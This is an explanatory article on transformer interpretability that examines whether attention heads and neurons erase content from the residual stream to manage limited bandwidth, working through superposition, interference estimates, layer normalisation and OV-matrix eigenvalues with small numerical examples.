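# The bandwidth argument for memory management in transformers

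## How components write to the residual stream and how they could erase from it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including the ones that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network processes the text in a stack of layers, which pass information to one another through a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. In 2021 a group at the AI company Anthropic suggested that the stream is crowded, and that some parts of the network may therefore erase what earlier parts wrote there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations a trained network performs, have been testing that idea since. The arithmetic behind it is simple and can mostly be shown in two dimensions.

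### A running sum

The network first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, which is the starting state of the residual stream for that token. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze. In large models it can have tens of thousands.

Each layer then adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, in which several heads work in parallel. Each head takes information from the streams of the current token and earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A "component" can be a head, a single neuron or a whole MLP layer.

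Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for one layer in two steps. If *h* is the stream as the layer finds it, then:

*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The next layer starts from *h*″ and repeats the process. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs so far. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses that this decomposition into the contributions of identifiable components is exact.

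A neuron reads from the residual stream by multiplying each number in the stream by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The sum measures how much of a certain direction, the neuron's read direction, the stream contains. The neuron passes this sum through a fixed curve (the activation function) and then writes by adding a second fixed direction, its write direction, to the stream, scaled by the function's output. The read and write directions need not be related.

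After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. Higher scores become higher probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, each token's score is a sum, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* how to split it into each component's direct contribution.

### Why nothing disappears on its own

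Both lines of the update add to the old stream without scaling or replacing it. Whatever a head in layer 2 adds is therefore still in the sum at layer 40, unless some component in between adds its negative. The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) concludes that information stays in the stream until another layer deletes it, so the stream's dimensions come to resemble memory or bandwidth. Bandwidth here means how much information the stream can carry between layers, which depends roughly on the number of dimensions.

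When a program stores a new value at a memory address, it replaces the old one, but a standard transformer has no instruction for replacing a value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Delta Learning* that "Addition can only accumulate", so to revise something an earlier layer wrote, a layer has to infer the present value and output the difference itself.

The order in which components read and write also limits what they can erase. All heads in a layer read the same state of the stream, so one head cannot read and cancel what another head in that layer is adding. The MLP in the same layer can, because it reads the stream after attention has written to it.

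Ordinary writes to the residual stream can bury old content without erasing it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length of the stream vector tends to grow with depth, since even an update at right angles to the stream adds to its squared length. Suppose one component writes a vector of length 3, and 99 later ones each write a vector of length 3 at right angles to it and to one another. The stream now has length 30. The first write is still there at full size, but its length is only a tenth of the stream's. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) makes the same distinction between burying and erasing, and its experimental architecture has a scratchpad stream with an explicit way to erase.

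Some other designs also depart from the pure running sum. *Deep Delta Learning* describes a gate that can overwrite the stream along a chosen direction. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the stream as depth increases, to keep it from growing too large. Rescaling can't remove one item selectively, because it shrinks all the old content by the same factor. For example, halving (3, 1) gives (1.5, 0.5), which has the same proportions.

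### Erasure with two numbers

In a residual stream with only two dimensions, the vector (3, 1) could hold two pieces of information. An early component wrote the 3 along the direction (1, 0), and the 1 along (0, 1) is separate information that should be kept. A later component reads the 3 along (1, 0) and writes (−3, 0). The sum is (0, 1), which erases the first piece of information without changing the second.

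Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe erasure in three steps. A component writes to the residual stream, later components use what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads the same content and writes a negative version of it. To measure how much of a write survives, they define the projection ratio. If *b* is the original write and *a* is the stream at some later point, the ratio is the dot product *a* · *b* divided by the squared length of *b*. It is 1 when the write is fully present and 0 when none of it is left along its own direction.

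The later component need not get the amount right. With *b* = (3, 0), the possibilities look like this:

| Later component writes | Stream afterwards | Projection ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 1) | 1 | the write persists |
| (−2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/3 | partial erasure |
| (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | full erasure |
| (−4, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1/3 | slight overshoot |
| (−6, 0) | (−3, 1) | −1 | the sign flips, the size stays |

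In the last row, the component reads 3 and writes −6, which leaves −3 in the stream. Later components can read −3 as easily as 3, so writing strongly against a value doesn't necessarily erase it. Partial erasure can also fail to remove the information, because if a component always leaves a third of the original value, a later one can recover it by multiplying by three, as long as other content doesn't drown it out.

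The projection ratio also distinguishes erasing a write from burying it under others. In the example of the hundred writes, the first write's ratio stays at 1 throughout because the later writes are orthogonal to it. But the ratio doesn't show why a write shrank. A component that always writes (−3, 0), whatever the stream contains, would produce the full-erasure row by coincidence. If the stream were (0, 1), the same component would change it to (−3, 1), adding content in a direction that had none. To erase in the proper sense, a component must read the stream first, so that the amount it removes depends on the amount present.

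### What an eraser looks like in the weights

Researchers often look for erasure in a model's weights, without running any text through it. For neurons, they compute the cosine similarity between the direction a neuron reads along and the direction it writes along, which is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The neuron in the example reads along (1, 0) and writes along (−1, 0), so its cosine is −1. A neuron with a cosine between −1 and 0 can remove part of the item it reads while also writing along another direction. For example, a neuron that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6. If the stream is (3, 1) and the activation function passes the 3 through unchanged, the neuron adds (−1.8, 2.4) and the stream becomes (1.2, 3.4).

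Many activation functions let positive inputs through and map negative ones to zero or nearly zero, which further complicates erasure. A neuron that can cancel a value of 3 along some direction in the residual stream does almost nothing when the value is −3.

A head reads and writes through its OV matrix, the product of its output and value matrices, rather than having a single read direction. This matrix determines what the head writes given what it reads, while the attention pattern separately determines which tokens the head reads from and with what weight. To cancel content at a token's own position, a head would ordinarily have to read that position, so attention from a token to itself (own-position attention) matters for the argument.

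An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips but does not turn, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Suppose a head's OV matrix has (1, 0) as an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, and (0, 1) as an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Given the input (3, 1), the head writes (−3, 0), and adding this to the input completely erases the first component. A positive eigenvalue would reinforce the direction instead, and Elhage and colleagues use positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies.

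How much a head erases depends on both the eigenvalue and the attention weight, because the two are multiplied. If the head gives its own position a weight *w*, and the other tokens it reads hold nothing along that direction, then the fraction left is 1 + *w* × eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 with full attention leaves nothing. The same eigenvalue with half the attention leaves half, and an eigenvalue of −2 with full attention leaves −1, the sign flip from the table. Zhang and colleagues get the same kind of expression for their gate β, where the fraction left along the edited direction is 1 − β if the target is zero. Their 1 − β is the eigenvalue of the whole update, including the old stream, so full erasure corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0, compared with −1 for the OV matrix by itself.

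### Layer normalisation

The equations still omit layer normalisation, which makes exact erasure harder. In most modern transformers, each component reads a copy of the stream that layer normalisation has rescaled to a standard size, then adds its output to the stream itself. The compact form of the update in *Depth Memory* (2026) shows both steps. The original version of layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the stream's numbers before rescaling them. RMSNorm, a common variant, only divides them by their root mean square.

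RMSNorm maps both (3, 1) and (6, 2) to roughly (1.34, 0.45). A head that reads only the normalized stream, with the same attention, therefore writes the same vector in both cases. If that vector cancels the 3 in the first stream, it removes only half of the 6 in the second and leaves (3, 2). *Scaling Adaptive Depth* argues more generally that a layer reading a normalized stream cannot adapt to the length of the stream it adds to. This is slightly too strong, because a stream could keep one coordinate at a fixed raw size, and that coordinate's normalized value would then reveal the stream's length. Still, real erasure is likely to be approximate and to vary from token to token.

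Interpretability work mostly ignores layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues omit it from their notation on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it amounts to a single rescaling factor and a linear step that neighbouring weights can absorb. This omission is reasonable when studying which direction a component writes in, but less safe when measuring how much of an earlier write remains.

### Erasure and memory management

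A component erases when it reads something an earlier component wrote and adds its negative, cancelling all or part of it. Calling this memory management is a stronger claim, because it says the purpose of the erasure is to free room in the stream, beyond describing its effect. A trained network has no intentions, so "purpose" has to refer to why training produced these weights. The claim is that training settled on them because clearing the direction made room for other content, and the extra room improved the model's predictions.

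A component can erase information for reasons other than freeing space. Suppose the 3 along (1, 0) raises the score of the word "top" when the unembedding reads the stream at the end. A later component detects evidence that "bottom" is the better guess and writes (−3, 0). This erasure corrects the prediction, so it would be worth doing even in a stream with a million empty dimensions. Now suppose instead that the 3 marks the start of a name, that two heads in the middle layers have already used it, and that a later layer needs the direction for something unrelated. Writing the same (−3, 0) is then memory management, because it frees the direction for the later layer.

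Elhage and colleagues wrote only of "hints" that some neurons and heads may manage memory. A footnote adds that the same components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would fit the "top" and "bottom" account at least as well. Later writing has tended to treat erasure and memory management as the same thing. Janiak and colleagues define erasure in their three steps without mentioning space in the residual stream, then describe it as a form of memory management. Under that usage, finding any component that cancels an earlier write confirms the 2021 hypothesis by definition.

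Most of the dispute is about whether one component cancels another to free space in the residual stream. Researchers can use weights and activations to show that the cancelling happens, and how completely. To show that it happens to free space, they also need evidence that space was scarce and that the model would erase less if it had more.

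## The counting argument and whether it holds

The idea that a transformer might manage its memory goes back to a few paragraphs in a December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The paper is mostly about very small models, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and these paragraphs are an aside about larger ones. Elhage and colleagues reason that a transformer computes far more numbers than its residual stream has dimensions to carry, so bandwidth should be in very high demand.

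Elhage and colleagues are more cautious about erasure. "Perhaps because of this high demand", they write, they have seen "hints" that some neurons and heads "may" clear dimensions that other layers set. Their evidence, in the same footnote that allows for conditional deletion, is that some neurons have strongly negative cosines, and some heads have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to their own position. They do not name the models in which they saw these patterns or say how many neurons and heads were involved.

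"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argues that the residual stream is crowded, reports that some components appear to erase information from it, and suggests that the crowding is perhaps the reason. Janiak and colleagues still described this connection as speculation in 2023, and Ferrando and colleagues listed it as a hypothesis in 2024.

### Counting neurons and dimensions

In 2021 models, an MLP layer typically had four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, for a total of 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per dimension. The remaining 25 layers have another 100 neurons per dimension that read from it. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 neurons in the first half communicate with 100,000 in the second half through 1,000 numbers.

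This count leaves out attention. Each head produces a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, before its output matrix maps that vector into the stream. In the usual design of the time, the heads in a layer together produced one number per stream dimension. Including these numbers raises the total from 100 to 125.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model from Meta, gives enough detail to redo the count for a current transformer. The model has 52 layers, a stream of 6,656 dimensions and 19,968 neurons per layer, or 3 neurons per dimension. Each layer also has 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each, which adds 4,096 attention outputs, or about 0.6 per dimension. By layer 26 the total is about 94 values per dimension, 78 of them from neurons, so the 2021 figure is still about right.

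Attention contributes much more in other models. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a stream of 5,376 dimensions and 32 heads per layer, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). Each head produces 256 values in 50 of the 60 layers and 512 in the other ten, so attention alone computes about 1.5 values per stream dimension in most layers and about 3 in the rest.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count because they split each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the dimensions of one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts of 768 neurons in every layer and uses 8 of them per token. It also lists Qwen3-8B, which has ordinary MLP layers. The table shows only neuron counts.

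| Model | Stream dimensions | Neurons per layer | Neurons per dimension, per layer | Neurons per dimension by the middle of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 example, 50 layers | *d* | 4*d* | 4 | 100 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, 52 layers | 6,656 | 19,968 | 3 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 48 layers, all neurons | 2,048 | 98,304 | 48 | 1,152 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, neurons in use for one token | 2,048 | 6,144 | 3 | 72 |

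The stream belongs to a single token, and an expert that doesn't process the token writes nothing to its stream. The relevant number for the mixture-of-experts model is therefore 72. The 1,152 figure is the number of different things the model could write, which is a much weaker reason to expect crowding.

### From the count to erasure

The count is correct, but by itself it says nothing about erasure. To get there, the argument needs something like these premises:

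1. The layers compute many more values than the stream has dimensions.
2. Each value is a separate message that later layers need.
3. A message takes up room for as long as it stays in the sum.
4. The stream can carry only about one message per dimension.

Taken strictly, these premises imply that transformers can't work. A single MLP layer in Muse Glimmer computes three values per stream dimension, so the stream would overflow in the first layer. Erasure wouldn't help, because even an empty stream couldn't hold one layer's output. Transformers do work, so at least one premise must be false as stated. The question is whether a weaker version still gives a reason to erase.

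The claim that every value is a separate message is the easiest to reject. An MLP layer's output depends entirely on the stream it reads, so it adds no information in the strict sense. New information enters a token's stream through the embedding and attention to other tokens. An MLP layer puts information into a form that later layers can use directly, and the stream may run out of room for values in that form.

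Several neurons can also work together to compute one value. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a small circuit that checks whether two numbers *x* and *y* are equal. It starts from the sign of *x* − *y*, which is 1, 0 or −1. One neuron outputs 1 if the sign is positive, another outputs 1 if it is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The circuit subtracts both outputs from 1, so the result is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they differ. Later layers need only this result, not the two neurons' separate outputs.

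Attention outputs overlap in a similar way. In Muse Glimmer, 16 heads share each value matrix. If several of those heads attend to the same token, they start from the same 128 numbers, so the 4,096 attention outputs are not 4,096 independent pieces of information about that token.

Most values are also inactive at any given moment. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and most features are absent from most text. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that most feature activations are zero on natural inputs. In the mixture-of-experts model, 120 of the 128 experts write nothing for a given token, by design.

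### How long an output has to last

Some outputs are needed for only one step. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes an experiment on small two-layer transformers trained to sort sequences. The researchers let the first MLP read the output of the first attention layer, then subtracted that output from the residual stream, so the second layer received only the token's embedding and the first MLP's output. They found that the MLP's output already contained what the model needed from the attention output to produce the answer.

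They similarly subtracted the first MLP's output just before the model made its prediction. In some of the models, this output was still needed at that point because the second layer had not fully captured its information. So even two consecutive outputs can differ in how long they need to be kept.

If many outputs are useful only briefly, the stream has to keep far fewer of them at any one layer than have been computed so far. But a standard transformer keeps them in the sum whether or not later layers need them, so an eraser could usefully remove the short-lived ones. In the sorting experiment, the researchers removed the leftover attention output themselves. The unmodified models carried it to the end and still sorted correctly, so there was little need to clear it in such a small model.

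An old output can also remain in the stream without being easy to read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that layer 30 cannot select layer 3's output from the running sum, because it sees only the total. The information has to survive everything the layers in between have added. So the premise that content takes up room while it stays in the sum is roughly right, but it doesn't establish how much room old content takes up or how much it interferes with reading everything else.

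### More features than dimensions

The premise of one message per dimension is false. Elhage and colleagues did not rely on it, since they wrote that the neurons must be "communicating in superposition". Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses it to show how much depends on the component that reads the features. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores the first minus the second. If only the first is on, the stored number is 1, and if only the second is on, it is −1. One neuron that responds to positive numbers and another that responds to negative ones can therefore recover both features.

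The two neurons fail only when both features are on at once, because the features then cancel to 0, the same value as when both are off. If each feature is on independently for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in 10,000, and the neurons recover about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout, with no activation function, can recover at most half, however rare the features are.

Small networks learn such arrangements in training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes models that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the models kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were active less often, the models stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, the models stored all five as a pentagon.

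Language models have to do something similar at their output. *Adversarial Attacks* points out that Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model, turns a stream of 4,096 dimensions into scores for more than 128,000 tokens, or over 31 per dimension. The embeddings may be packed into even fewer dimensions. Elhage and colleagues analyzed the embeddings and unembeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In models with wide streams, most of the variation was in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, some shared between the two and some used by only one.

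They concluded that most dimensions are free for other layers to use. This means that the stream starts out mostly empty, which is a little at odds with their worry about crowding but doesn't contradict it, because 25 layers of output can fill the space. Also, a direction with little variation may still carry something that the model uses.

The number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how much information the stream could hold. Shi and colleagues point out that one must also assume a precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode anything. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and the components reading the stream can distinguish steps of 0.1, then each coordinate has 21 possible values, or about 4.4 bits. A stream of 6,656 dimensions could then hold up to about 29,000 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. But only an ideal decoder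 could recover that much, and neurons read the stream in a much simpler way.

For simple readers, the width needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a theorem about a single linear reader that must recover every combination of active features to within a fixed error. The width it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible features. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input can work with a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, but a single neuron cannot solve such a problem.

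### How much the active features interfere

A short calculation shows the effect of each extra active feature. Suppose the stream has *d* dimensions and *k* features are active, each with value 1. Each feature has its own direction, a randomly chosen unit vector *u*ᵢ, and the stream is the sum *h* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ.

To read the first feature, a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with *u*₁:

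*u*₁ · *h* = 1 + (*u*₁ · *u*₂) + … + (*u*₁ · *u*ₖ)

The 1 is the correct value. The other *k* − 1 terms are interference, the error from features whose directions partly overlap with *u*₁.

To find the typical size of one term, rotate the space so that *u*₁ lies along the first axis. The term *u*₁ · *u*₂ is then the first coordinate of *u*₂. Since *u*₂ has length 1, its *d* squared coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each squared coordinate averages 1/*d*. The coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/*d*. The *k* − 1 terms are independent, which means that their variances add:

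variance of the interference = (*k* − 1)/*d*

standard deviation = √((*k* − 1)/*d*)

With 512 dimensions and 50 active features, the standard deviation is √(49/512), or about 0.31. With 25 active features it falls to √(24/512), or about 0.22.

This difference has a disproportionately large effect on error rates. Suppose a neuron treats a feature as present if it reads more than 0.5. The interference is approximately normally distributed, so the neuron misses a feature that is present about 5% of the time with 50 active features, and about 1% of the time with 25. It wrongly detects an absent feature at about the same rates. If the model has 10,000 possible features, nearly all absent at any moment, neurons would wrongly detect about 550 of them with 50 active features and about 120 with 25.

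The formula for interference depends only on how many features are active, not on how many are possible. So a stream can have a direction for each of a million features with little interference if few of them are active at once. But features that earlier layers switched on and later layers no longer use still add interference, because they remain in the sum.

Suppose that each layer activates five new features in a stream of 512 dimensions. If nothing removes them, 50 are active after ten layers and the interference is 0.31. After 40 layers, 200 are active and the interference is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5. If components erase each feature five layers after it appears, the number of active features stays at 25 and the interference at 0.22, however deep the network is.

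Erasing a feature is also fairly safe for the others. A component that subtracts everything along *u*₁ removes the first feature and a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. A component that then reads the second feature gets a value reduced by a fraction equal to the square of the overlap *u*₁ · *u*₂, which is 1/512 on average.

Trained networks don't use random directions, but on average their directions can't overlap much less than random ones do. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of a set of directions. For 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is an average squared overlap of 0.00185 per pair, compared with 0.00195 for random directions. Training can instead change which features overlap, for example by giving opposite directions to two features that never occur together. It can also give neurons a negative bias, which filters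 out small amounts of interference but also weakens the true signal.

A wide stream also reduces interference. In Muse Glimmer's 6,656 dimensions, the interference from 50 active features would have a standard deviation of only 0.09, and it would take about 640 active features to reach 0.31. The formula doesn't give the number of features active at once in a real model, so we can't use it alone to determine whether a model of that size is short of room.

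### Whether the model has to erase

Superposition therefore means that a transformer doesn't have to erase old content to avoid running out of space. The stream degrades gradually as more features become active, but it never becomes full. Erasing is still useful because removing a feature that later layers no longer need makes every other active feature slightly easier to read.

Whether training produces components that erase old content depends on the alternatives. Erasing uses a neuron or attention head that could do something else. Later neurons could instead read along directions orthogonal to the old content, which requires nothing extra when there is little of it but becomes harder as it accumulates. Old content can also become a smaller share of the residual stream as later layers add to it, and Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements in which the stream's norm grew exponentially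 with depth in several language models.

The formula suggests a way to test the explanation. Interference depends on the ratio of *k* to *d*, so doubling the width reduces it about as much as halving the number of active features. If components erase to reduce interference, models trained with wider streams should benefit less from erasing. Experiments that change the stream's width are therefore important to the dispute.

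### Resets in transformers that repeat their layers

Theorists have shown exactly why a component would clear the stream in one kind of transformer, and the reason is unrelated to crowding. This kind, called a universal or looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such a network can solve certain problems, including recognising regular languages, if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Recognising a regular language means deciding whether a string fits a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. For a string of 1,024 tokens, their construction runs a block of eight layers ten times, followed by nine final layers.

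Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs treat the coordinates of the stream as memory cells. Suppose a layer in the block writes a 1 into a cell to mark a token as still active in the calculation. On the next pass, the same layer writes to the same cell, because it has the same weights. If the correct value is now 0, the layer adds 0 and the cell still holds the old 1. The block therefore has to reset its temporary cells to 0 and correct any others it reuses. Merrill and Sabharwal call this "memory management".

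Layer normalisation would normally make an exact reset difficult. The construction gets around this by storing either the values −1, 0 and 1 or vectors of a known length, and by giving each layer a mask that selects particular cells before normalisation. The layer can then read the contents of those cells and add their exact negative. For other values, the construction adds a copy of the layer that wrote them, with all its signs flipped. The copy recomputes the value from the same inputs, which must still be in the stream, and subtracts it.

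One of their building blocks divides whole numbers. Given 17 and 5, it produces the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. Six layers do the calculation and leave behind intermediate results, such as markers for the multiples of 5 and the positions of neighbouring tokens. A seventh layer resets whatever remains of these to 0 so that the block can run again.

Even with a million spare dimensions, a repeated layer would need these resets, because its weights fix which cells it writes to. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so each could write to fresh cells and leave the old ones alone. That would use more cells with every layer, and clearing old cells would then save room, as in the 2021 hypothesis. The proofs for repeated layers don't depend on this additional reason for clearing cells.

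Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights in these constructions by hand and used an idealised form of attention as well as the mask, which standard transformers lack. They also trained transformers with ordinary layers, each with its own weights, on a task that requires tracking a changing state. They measured how accuracy depended on depth and width but did not look for resets.

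## Negative eigenvalues in attention heads

Merrill and Sabharwal built their resets by hand, but the footnote by Elhage and colleagues describes trained heads that have large negative OV eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current position. How much such a head cancels depends on three numbers, one of which is the eigenvalue.

### What such a head does to the stream

Let *v* be an eigenvector of a head's OV matrix with eigenvalue λ, and suppose the current token's stream contains *c* times *v*, plus other content. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a number *s*, which is roughly the typical size of its coordinates, so the head reads *c*/*s* times *v*. If *a* is its attention to its own position, it writes *a*λ*c*/*s* times *v* into the original stream, which still contains the full *c*:

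new *c* = *c* + *a*λ*c*/*s* = *c*(1 + *a*λ/*s*)

The factor in brackets is the fraction of the content that remains. Setting *s* = 1 gives the simpler formula for a head without layer normalisation.

| Own-position attention *a* | Eigenvalue λ | Scale *s* | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | −3 | 1 | −140% |
| 0.8 | −1 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.8 | −12.5 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −10 | 1 | 0% |

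The head in the first row erases well. If its eigenvalue were three times as large, it would flip the content's sign and leave more content than was there before. If its eigenvalue stayed at −1 but the stream's coordinates were ten times larger, it would remove only 8%. The eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't show how much a head erases. Since the stream tends to grow with depth, a head in a late layer needs a more negative eigenvalue than one in an early layer to erase the same fraction.

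The scale *s* also differs between tokens. The head in the fourth row leaves half of the original value on a token where *s* is 20, but flips its sign and keeps its size where *s* is 5.

The formula leaves out what the head brings in from other tokens. With *a* = 0.8, the remaining 0.2 of the attention goes to other tokens, and the same negative eigenvalue applies to their content. Suppose the current token and all the others hold 3 along *v*, with λ = −1 and *s* = 1. The head reduces the current token's content to 0.6, then the contribution from the other tokens subtracts another 0.6, leaving 0. If the others hold −3 instead, the result is 1.2. This interference is much larger for the head in the last row of the table, which erases the current token's content completely but also subtracts nine times the average content of the other tokens. This is why the signature requires attention *mainly*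 to the head's own position.

Layer normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Ferrando and colleagues describe how to fold these weights into the OV matrix. The eigenvalues of the combined matrix are the ones that matter, and they can have the opposite sign to those of the original matrix. For example, if an OV matrix multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the learned weight for that coordinate is also −1, the combined eigenvalue is +1, and the head reinforces the coordinate it seemed to erase.

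Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) demonstrated a reversal of this kind in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. They applied the same attention layer to an image 128 times with positive normalisation weights, and did the same with negative ones. When normalisation came before attention, as in most language models, the negative weights reversed the layer's effect. They also point out that no general rule is known for finding the eigenvalues of a product of matrices from those of the separate matrices, so anyone checking a real model has to multiply the matrices first.

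### Where eigenvalues mislead

Elhage and colleagues note that a random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. They found roughly this distribution in the OV matrices of their own models before training. So a trained head with many negative eigenvalues is remarkable only if they are more numerous or larger than expected by chance.

Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the matrix both rotates and scales content. Take a head that attends only to its own position, reads (*x*, *y*) and writes (−*x* − *y*, *x* − *y*). Its eigenvalues are −1 + *i* and −1 − *i*. If the stream is (3, 0), the head writes (−3, 3) and the stream becomes (0, 3). All of the content has moved to the second dimension, so the head has freed no room, even though the real part of its eigenvalues is −1 and the projection ratio of the original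 write is now 0, as they would be for complete erasure.

Trained attention heads can have eigenvalues with negative real parts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examines a model with one layer and two heads that had learned to identify which of two people in a sentence receives an action. One head simply copied. In the other, half of the eigenvalues were real and positive, and half were complex with negative real parts.

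Researchers often summarise a head's eigenvalues by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. This works reasonably well for finding heads that copy, but it can miss a head that also erases. For example, a head with one eigenvalue of −1 and 63 eigenvalues of 0.1 scores 0.73, which suggests copying, but the head may completely erase one direction.

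Eigenvectors that are not perpendicular cause a different problem. Suppose a head reads (*x*, *y*) and writes (4*y* − *x*, 0), again with full attention to its own position and *s* = 1. The direction (1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, and (4, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. If the stream is (3, 1), the head writes (1, 0) and the stream becomes (4, 1), so the first coordinate grows even though its direction has an eigenvalue of −1.

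The formula still holds in this example if *c* is measured in terms of the two eigenvectors. Since (3, 1) is (4, 1) minus (1, 0), *c* is −1 along (1, 0), and the head does reduce it to 0. However, this increases the first coordinate, so a later component that reads that coordinate gets a larger value than before. Elhage and colleagues give the corresponding warning for copying, that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens it reads.

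A head may also have a strongly negative eigenvalue along a direction that the stream never uses. In that case *c* is always close to 0 and there is nothing to erase. The eigenvalue depends only on the matrix, so it cannot be used to tell which directions are in use. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) shows how much the choice of input can matter. It passed vectors through the OV matrices in the first layer of a small model and fitted a straight line from input to output. The line explained about 83% of the variation for vectors from the model's own stream, but only about 60% for random vectors. These heads seemed to copy, and did so more faithfully on the inputs they normally receive.

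### How much one head could erase

The size of an attention head limits how much of the residual stream it can clear. In GPT-2 small, each head projects the stream's 768 dimensions down to 64 before writing back. Its OV matrix therefore has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, so one head can erase at most 64 dimensions, or a twelfth of the stream. To clear the whole stream, all twelve heads in a layer would each have to erase a different 64 dimensions.

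Attention heads in many recent models can erase fewer dimensions this way, because several heads share a value matrix. Muse Glimmer 30B has only two value matrices per layer, each producing 128 numbers. What the heads in a layer write from their own position depends on at most these 256 numbers, so together they can erase at most 256 dimensions, or just under 4% of the stream. The MLP in the same layer has thousands of neurons, each with its own read direction, so if a model of this kind clears much of its stream, its neurons are better suited to do it.

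Superposition complicates the limit somewhat. The 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 head may contain parts of far more than 64 features, so clearing those dimensions removes a little of each feature. A feature whose direction is unrelated to the head would lose a twelfth of its squared length on average. To remove one feature and leave its neighbours mostly intact, the head should have one large negative eigenvalue along that feature and small eigenvalues elsewhere.

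### Other jobs for the same weights

A head with negative eigenvalues has a different effect when it attends to other tokens than when it attends to the current one. Suppose the current token has a component of 0 along *v*, an earlier token has a component of 3, and the head gives the earlier token 0.8 of its attention. With λ = −1 and *s* = 1, the head writes −2.4 into a direction that was empty, which makes the stream more crowded.

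*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the scores of words that it attends to earlier in the text. A LessWrong forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, describes heads that map a word to its opposite. In several models, the largest eigenvalues of these heads had negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. The post suggests that this is how the head inverts a word's meaning, but the eigenvalues alone would not distinguish it from a head that erases information.

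Negative eigenvalues can also prevent oversmoothing, a problem Dovonon and colleagues studied in which the vectors of different tokens become too similar as they pass through more layers. Suppose two tokens have components 3 and 1 along *v*, each attends equally to both, and λ is −1. The head subtracts the average, 2, from both components and leaves 1 and −1, which removes what the tokens had in common and keeps their difference. With λ = 1, the head would instead add the average and leave 5 and 3, making the tokens relatively more alike.

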